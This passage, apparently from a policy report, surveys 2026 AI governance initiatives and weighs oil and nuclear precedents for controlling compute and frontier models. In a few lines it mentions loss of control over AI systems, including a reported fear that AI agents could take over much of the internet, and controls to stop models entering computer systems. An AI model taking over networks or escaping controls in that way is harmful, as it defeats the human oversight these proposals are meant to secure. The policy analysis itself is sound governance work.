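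Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord after a conversation the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. No Chinese company signed it. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither signed. The text had no penalties or timetable, which may help explain how the companies agreed in about a week.

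The government has since added some detail. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

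The two international initiatives came in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

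| Initiative | What is binding | Who stayed out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan, September | Nothing in law; Anthropic made promises of its own | The plan needs other companies and governments for its later steps | Anthropic has delayed training and admitted evaluators |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign companies | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
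| Paris Call, 9 November | Nothing | The United States, China, Google and Meta | No deadlines or common limits on risk |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November | Nothing | The US government opposes formal global structures | Governments have until November 2027 |

Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord. No single set of promises yet covers all the leading American companies, let alone the Chinese ones. Companies promised more than before because of the safety failures of 2026, but the United States and China did not accept a common limit.

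### Preparing for a crisis or acting before one

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft agreements before a crisis, with the scope and main duties settled and separate modules for different kinds of crisis. Government AI safety institutes would get formal emergency roles, and governments would decide beforehand what events should trigger emergency powers and how courts would oversee their use. Companies would build ways to shut their systems down quickly. Officials would set up direct lines to their counterparts abroad and rehearse with simulated emergencies.

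The historical evidence for this advice is better than the evidence that agreement needs a disaster. After Chernobyl, negotiators had guidelines to work from, and in 2008 finance ministers had a forum they could strengthen. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the ozone treaty. A complete American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to support it. That example fits poorly with the rest of their argument, since no sudden disaster persuaded the governments. But it strengthens the case for preparation, because a good draft can be useful whether or not there is a crisis.

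Preparation has limits. The oil importers designed their sharing system for another embargo, and it didn't fit the price shock that followed. Separate modules would help only if the drafters imagine roughly the right kinds of disaster. Haste is another danger, as the American swine flu programme of 1976 showed.

A crisis could also drive governments further apart. An AI disaster would probably begin with a particular company's model, and people would know or suspect which country it came from. If an American system damaged Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might treat it as an attack or as an excuse to speed up its own military work. Blame of this kind damaged cooperation over COVID-19. Governments might avoid some of it if scientists from both countries had already agreed on how to investigate an accident, which is another reason to prepare.

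The most serious objection to relying on a crisis is that there might be no chance to learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for threats to humanity's survival. Wilkinson and colleagues include loss of control over an AI system among their possible crises, but their plan assumes governments will still be able to meet, investigate and enforce new rules afterwards. Even a disaster well short of extinction might prevent this. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and keep control of it, which would disrupt the networks governments would need to coordinate a response.

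To see what the objection means for policy, suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI disaster over some period, and that a quarter of such disasters would be unrecoverable. A perfect plan for the aftermath could help with a recoverable disaster, which has a 15% chance of happening, but not with an unrecoverable one, which has a 5% chance. An early agreement that made every kind of disaster one-fifth less likely would reduce that 5% to 4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if some disasters would be unrecoverable, even a weak agreement beforehand can be worth having alongside the best emergency plan.

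Smaller accidents may come first and give governments time to react, as some did in 2026. But nobody can count on an accident that is bad enough to change governments' minds and mild enough to recover from. Governments would do better to use the warnings they already have, starting with agreements that require little of them. A duty to tell other countries about serious AI incidents is an obvious candidate, because governments accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. The shared alerts in the Paris Call are a voluntary version of this duty, but the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, have not signed the call.

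## Is AI like oil, like nuclear technology, or like neither?

People who compare AI with oil mostly want to know who will have access to it, and they are often talking about chips and data centres, which companies buy, rent and run short of. Those who compare it with nuclear technology mostly worry about what the models trained on those chips could do, especially the few that could cause serious harm.

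### Computing power as a strategic resource

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is the clearest statement of the oil view. It argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to both businesses and armies. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15%, and the European Union 5%. A flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, adjusted for inflation, even though the world now has far more computing power.

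AI also resembles oil in that private companies produce most of it and the whole economy uses it, so a government can't lock it away as it would a stock of plutonium. Oil policy developed around private companies, through taxes, safety rules, compulsory stocks and competition law. Governments that took oil as their model for AI would start with tools like these, and perhaps with an international body to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips.

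IAPS cites the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as evidence that governments can control such a resource. The embargo left Japan short of oil, but it also helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war for the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. If the example supports limits on chip sales, it also suggests that such limits could provoke conflict.

A common objection is that clever programming can reduce the need for chips. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, for about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that companies spend such savings on larger models and more users. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Companies' behaviour supports this reply, because they would be selling their chips if having fewer were an advantage.

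The 1973 oil crisis is a much better precedent for a shortage of AI chips than for a dangerous AI model. The crisis was a resource shock, whereas AI is a new technology. Exporters withheld a familiar fuel, and importers wanted their old supply back. The closest equivalent for AI would be a blockade or an earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A government worried about a dangerous model has a different problem, because the chips are arriving as usual and the danger comes from what somebody does with them. The oil importers could also agree to share supplies without having to ask whether each barrel was safe to pass on.

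### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed plans for applying nuclear precedents to AI. The plan begins with national rules. A company planning a training run above a set size, 10^26 operations at the time, would notify its government and later have to show that the run was acceptably safe. It would also protect its models from theft and let auditors check its data centres. One proposed check would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run, but the check would not reveal what the chip is computing.

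An International AI Agency would then check that each country enforced its rules. Like the IAEA, it would also promote peaceful uses and help countries share the benefits. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would first test models together and later try out data centre inspections.

The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, would play the role of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without rules certified by the agency couldn't import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners said.

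This is a better proposal than simply calling for an "IAEA for AI", because it gives countries a reason to accept inspectors. Chips may be a stronger inducement than the civilian technology that the nuclear treaty offered, since few countries ever wanted a nuclear power station and nearly all want AI. The AI supply chain is also more concentrated. According to Belfield, many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

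The largest AI data centres would also be very hard to hide. Belfield thought that by 2030 a company might train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The data centre would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

The plan is weakest in dealing with rivals. Another proposal, for the United States and its allies to build frontier AI together, leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Denying chips to China gives it a strong reason to make its own, and once it can, the threat to withhold them loses its force. The early steps have also proved easier to reverse than Belfield expected. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, an executive order that required companies to report large training runs.

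### What the critics get right

In June 2023, a month after OpenAI called for a body like the IAEA, Chatham House argued that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI". The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary gives three reasons for this view.

Its first reason is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so a country can do without it. A country that gave up advanced AI would put many of its industries at a disadvantage. This makes it much harder to persuade countries to accept a ban, but it also makes the threat of losing access more serious.

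The second is that AI has no *excludable* input, meaning an essential one that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the material elsewhere. It contrasts chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, and notes that software can spread without limit, while nuclear technology depends on raw materials found in particular places.

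That contrast is overstated, because the main nuclear bottleneck was enrichment equipment, not ore. Chip factories are a similar bottleneck, and for now an even narrower one. Abdul Qadeer Khan's sale of centrifuge designs shows that the technology behind such a bottleneck can spread. The critics have a stronger case about what the equipment produces, since anyone with a model's weights can copy them, while nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium.

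The third reason is that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country's first nuclear bomb transforms its strategic position, even if the bomb is old-fashioned. AI therefore offers no obvious threshold that a treaty could forbid countries to cross. This is also a problem for a scheme that Hatz describes, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from nuclear deterrence. Each power would refrain from trying to dominate through superintelligence because it expected rivals to sabotage its data centres. The rivals would need to agree on how close was too close, and there may be no equivalent of a test explosion to show when a power had reached that point.

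The critics don't mention an advantage of gradual value. If a slightly better model brings only a slightly better position, a small breach of an agreement gains little, so the agreement can work even if inspectors miss some small breaches. That stops being true if one company or country could turn a short lead into a permanent one. According to AI Frontiers, superintelligence might have this effect, but the idea is unproven.

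Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from used fuel. The line has been less clear in practice. France extracts plutonium to make fuel for ordinary reactors, and Röhrlich's history shows governments arguing for decades over what counted as peaceful. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas no equivalent measurement shows whether a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent.

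Nuclear history is least helpful on the public release of AI models. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general capability. Governments kept their bombs under guard, but AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. When a company also publishes a model's weights, users can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards (Klyman and Piliero), so controls have to work before release.

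Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch. Even without a treaty, a company could adopt a similar rule for releasing its most capable models.

The critics' own suggestions mostly concern behaviour. AI Frontiers favours standards bodies such as those for aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero point to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves, and to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments answerable for what their companies do in space. They also cite a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. A promise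 about behaviour still needs some way to catch violators, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking this one.

Rivals can sometimes share safety technology without agreeing to any limits. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Each country was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Hatz, citing Ding's research on this kind of cooperation, reports that more complex safety technologies require closer technical contact and more trust, because explaining them can reveal how the rest of the system works. A safety method built into a company's AI training process might therefore be harder to share than a simple method for shutting down an AI agent.

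### Property by property

| Property | Oil | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storability | Keeps for decades | Keeps for thousands of years | The chip keeps, but unused computing time is lost |
| Substitutes | Other fuels for electricity, few at short notice for transport | None for a nuclear bomb | Better algorithms, more of the older chips, or chips rented abroad |
| Visibility | Tankers and large tanks are easy to see | Inspectors can weigh it, but a small enrichment plant is easy to hide | Large data centres stand out, but single chips are easy to smuggle |
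| Suppliers | Dozens of countries, a few of them large exporters | Few countries make it; 6 to 59 firms make each controlled item | One to three firms at many steps |
| Owners | State companies in most large exporters, private companies elsewhere | Mostly governments, or companies under licence | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow, though centrifuges made secret enrichment easier | New chips every year or two, and faster progress in algorithms |

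Chips resemble fissile material in how few firms can make the equipment needed to produce them, and oil in who buys them and why. They differ from both in storability, because a chip's output, like a power station's, has to be used as it is produced. A government that stockpiled chips would be paying for idle machines that slowly fell behind newer ones.

The last row of the table matters most for any limit on computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations now will need far fewer in two years:

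10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

A company might have 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. It would need about 290 days for the first run and eight for the second, without buying or smuggling another chip. Even if algorithms improved only threefold each year, the second run would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would take 32 days.

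At a sixfold improvement per year, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in less than five months. A barrel of oil in storage holds the same energy after two years, and engines improve slowly: the American law of 1975 gave carmakers until 1985 to reach about twice the mileage of 1974. Fissile material also changes slowly, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades for the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

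To keep a threshold covering the same capability, a regulator would have to divide it by 36 after two years, which would bring in many smaller companies. Belfield instead expected the threshold to rise, so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. A single threshold cannot both keep covering the same capability and stay limited to the frontier.

A rule that stayed at 10^26 operations would soon miss models it was meant to cover, because after two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a company could match the result of a 10^26-operation run with a thirty-sixth of the computing. Belfield had said that significant algorithmic improvements would make the proposals "much less motivating".

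Chips would still matter, and IAPS calls compute "a major bottleneck for AI". Better algorithms let more people reach a given level of capability, but the companies with the most chips still advance fastest because they can run more experiments and serve more users. Controlling chips can therefore slow a rival at the frontier for some time, but it can't keep a given level of capability scarce for long. Inspectors might also do better to track a company's total number of chips than to measure single training runs, since chips affect the pace of research even when no run is very large.

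### Different precedents for different kinds of AI

In the 2024 RAND report, Vermeer argues that the right precedent for an AI system depends on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to build and use, and whether it relies on physical assets that can be monitored. AI that is dangerous, expensive and tied to such assets may suit a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology. AI that poses little risk may suit looser arrangements like those that govern the internet. AI that is dangerous but easy to get might need something like the rules for genetic engineering, and Vermeer advises caution about anything modelled on encryption policy.

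This is more useful than arguing about what AI in general resembles, but a system's category can change. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $300 million in computing today. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chip prices don't change, training an equivalent model will cost about $8 million in two years. Many universities and start-ups could then afford a system that once belonged with nuclear technology. Publication can speed this up. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download.

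So a government that adopted the scheme would need two sets of rules and a plan for moving systems from one to the other. The systems would also be moving into the category that is harder to govern. Biologists' self-restraint worked in 1974, when few laboratories could splice genes, and failed in 2018, when many could edit them. A nuclear-style regime for the newest models might still be worth having for the delay it creates. Officials could use two years to repair vulnerable computer systems or tighten controls on the materials for biological weapons before the same capability became cheap.

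### Markets and novelty

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the search for precedents itself. He argues that people who are uncertain turn to history and usually find a reassuring story, such as one in which governments managed the nuclear arms race. In his view, these people mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima and underestimate how new the present situation may be.

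In *what times are these*, Tooze argues that AI has driven the accumulation of capital in the United States since 2022 more than oil, finance or the military has. A government that stopped AI development could therefore set off a financial crisis, and investors, pension funds and the companies themselves all have reason to resist. The Manhattan Project was a government programme without such allies, and winding it down wouldn't have crashed the stock market.

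This is a good argument against a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire advanced AI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. It is a weaker argument against comparing AI with earlier technologies at all. Commercial demand also helped to defeat the American controls on encryption, and DuPont supported limits on CFCs only when it could see a profitable way to stop making them. Those cases suggest that AI companies will accept limits more easily if they can keep selling something. A delay before release, or a rule that applies to all competitors at once, would cost them much less than a halt.

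Not all the stories are consoling. Zaidi and Dafoe study the collapse of the 1946 Baruch Plan, a failure that better drafting probably couldn't have prevented. Tooze's warning applies best to people who cite today's IAEA and leave out the Baruch Plan.

### Testing a club and an inspectorate

Two proposals are worth putting through the six tests from the second chapter. One is a club of countries that would share access to computing power in a crisis, as the IEA's members agreed to share oil. The other is an inspectorate that would check frontier AI projects, as the IAEA checks civilian nuclear plants.

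| Test | Club like the IEA | Inspectorate like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same cause? | Yes for a cut in chip supplies, no for a dangerous model | Partly: a few firms control the equipment, but they can't control copies of a model |
| 2. Similar payoffs? | Only partly, because one member would supply nearly everything | Yes for most chip importers, no for the United States and China |
| 3. Similar speed? | No: chips age, and oil doesn't | No: a training run can finish before inspectors arrive |
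| 4. Can outsiders observe it? | Yes: operators can meter computing time | Large data centres yes, dangerous capabilities only through tests |
| 5. Do failures count? | The importers' scramble of 1979 counts against it | Secret work in Iraq and North Korea counts against it |
| 6. Does a second case agree? | Competition for COVID-19 vaccines suggests sharing is fragile | Chemical weapons inspections give it some support |

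The club's main difficulty is that most of its members would have little to share. Based on figures from IAPS, if every country except China joined and contributed in proportion to its capacity, the United States would provide 88% of the total. By comparison, it supplied 40% of the oil in the record release of 2026. The club would amount to an American promise to help the other members, who would have to decide how far to trust that promise.

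A stockpile of idle chips would also be a waste. It would be better to let companies use their chips normally but require them to hand over a share of computing time in an emergency. Hospitals and electricity networks that relied on AI could then keep working if a war cut off the supply of new chips or damaged a country's data centres. IEA members already put a similar duty on private owners by requiring oil companies to hold some of the countries' emergency stocks.

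The IEA's information system would be easier to copy than its reserves. Countries that buy chips could confidentially report orders, deliveries and available computing capacity to a secretariat, as the oil importers do with their stocks. This might discourage panic buying in a shortage. They could also copy the rule that emergency measures start automatically unless members vote to stop them. But they shouldn't copy the single trigger of a 7% loss of supply, which didn't fit the 1979 crisis and would fit the changeable chip market even less.

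The second test is the hardest for the inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed most of its obligations on countries without nuclear weapons and let the superpowers keep their arsenals. An agency for frontier AI would have to inspect mainly American and Chinese projects, because those two countries have about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. That is politically closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946 than to the treaty of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

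The nuclear model is also under strain in nuclear arms control itself. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to rebuild the treaty-based approach of the superpower era now that there are three nuclear "peers". It describes agreements about AI in nuclear forces as more promising. Presidents Biden and Xi made a start in November 2024 by agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a narrow agreement easily passes the second test, because neither side wants the other's software to start a war.

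The chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectorate Belfield mentions as a precedent, is a useful second case for inspections. Most chemical plants are privately owned and make ordinary products, just as most data centres serve ordinary customers. Companies have let international inspectors in for almost thirty years, under rules that protect their trade secrets, so private ownership and civilian use don't rule out inspection. But Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards, so this case gives no more assurance than the nuclear one that inspections will stop a determined government.

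Three parts of the nuclear regime could reasonably carry over to AI: counting the important equipment, making its sale conditional on inspection, and exchanging simple safety technology with rivals. Suppliers could start on the first two without China, as seven exporters did for nuclear equipment in 1975, though they should expect Chinese chips to weaken the arrangement over time. The nuclear regime's reliance on a fixed quantity of material should not carry over. An AI agency would need the power to change its thresholds every few months, and to test what models can do as well as count the operations used to train them.

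Sceptics and supporters of the nuclear comparison agree that AI governance should start with national rules. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield's reason is that an international agency would need national rules in place before it could check their enforcement. IAEA inspectors similarly start from each country's own accounts of its nuclear material.
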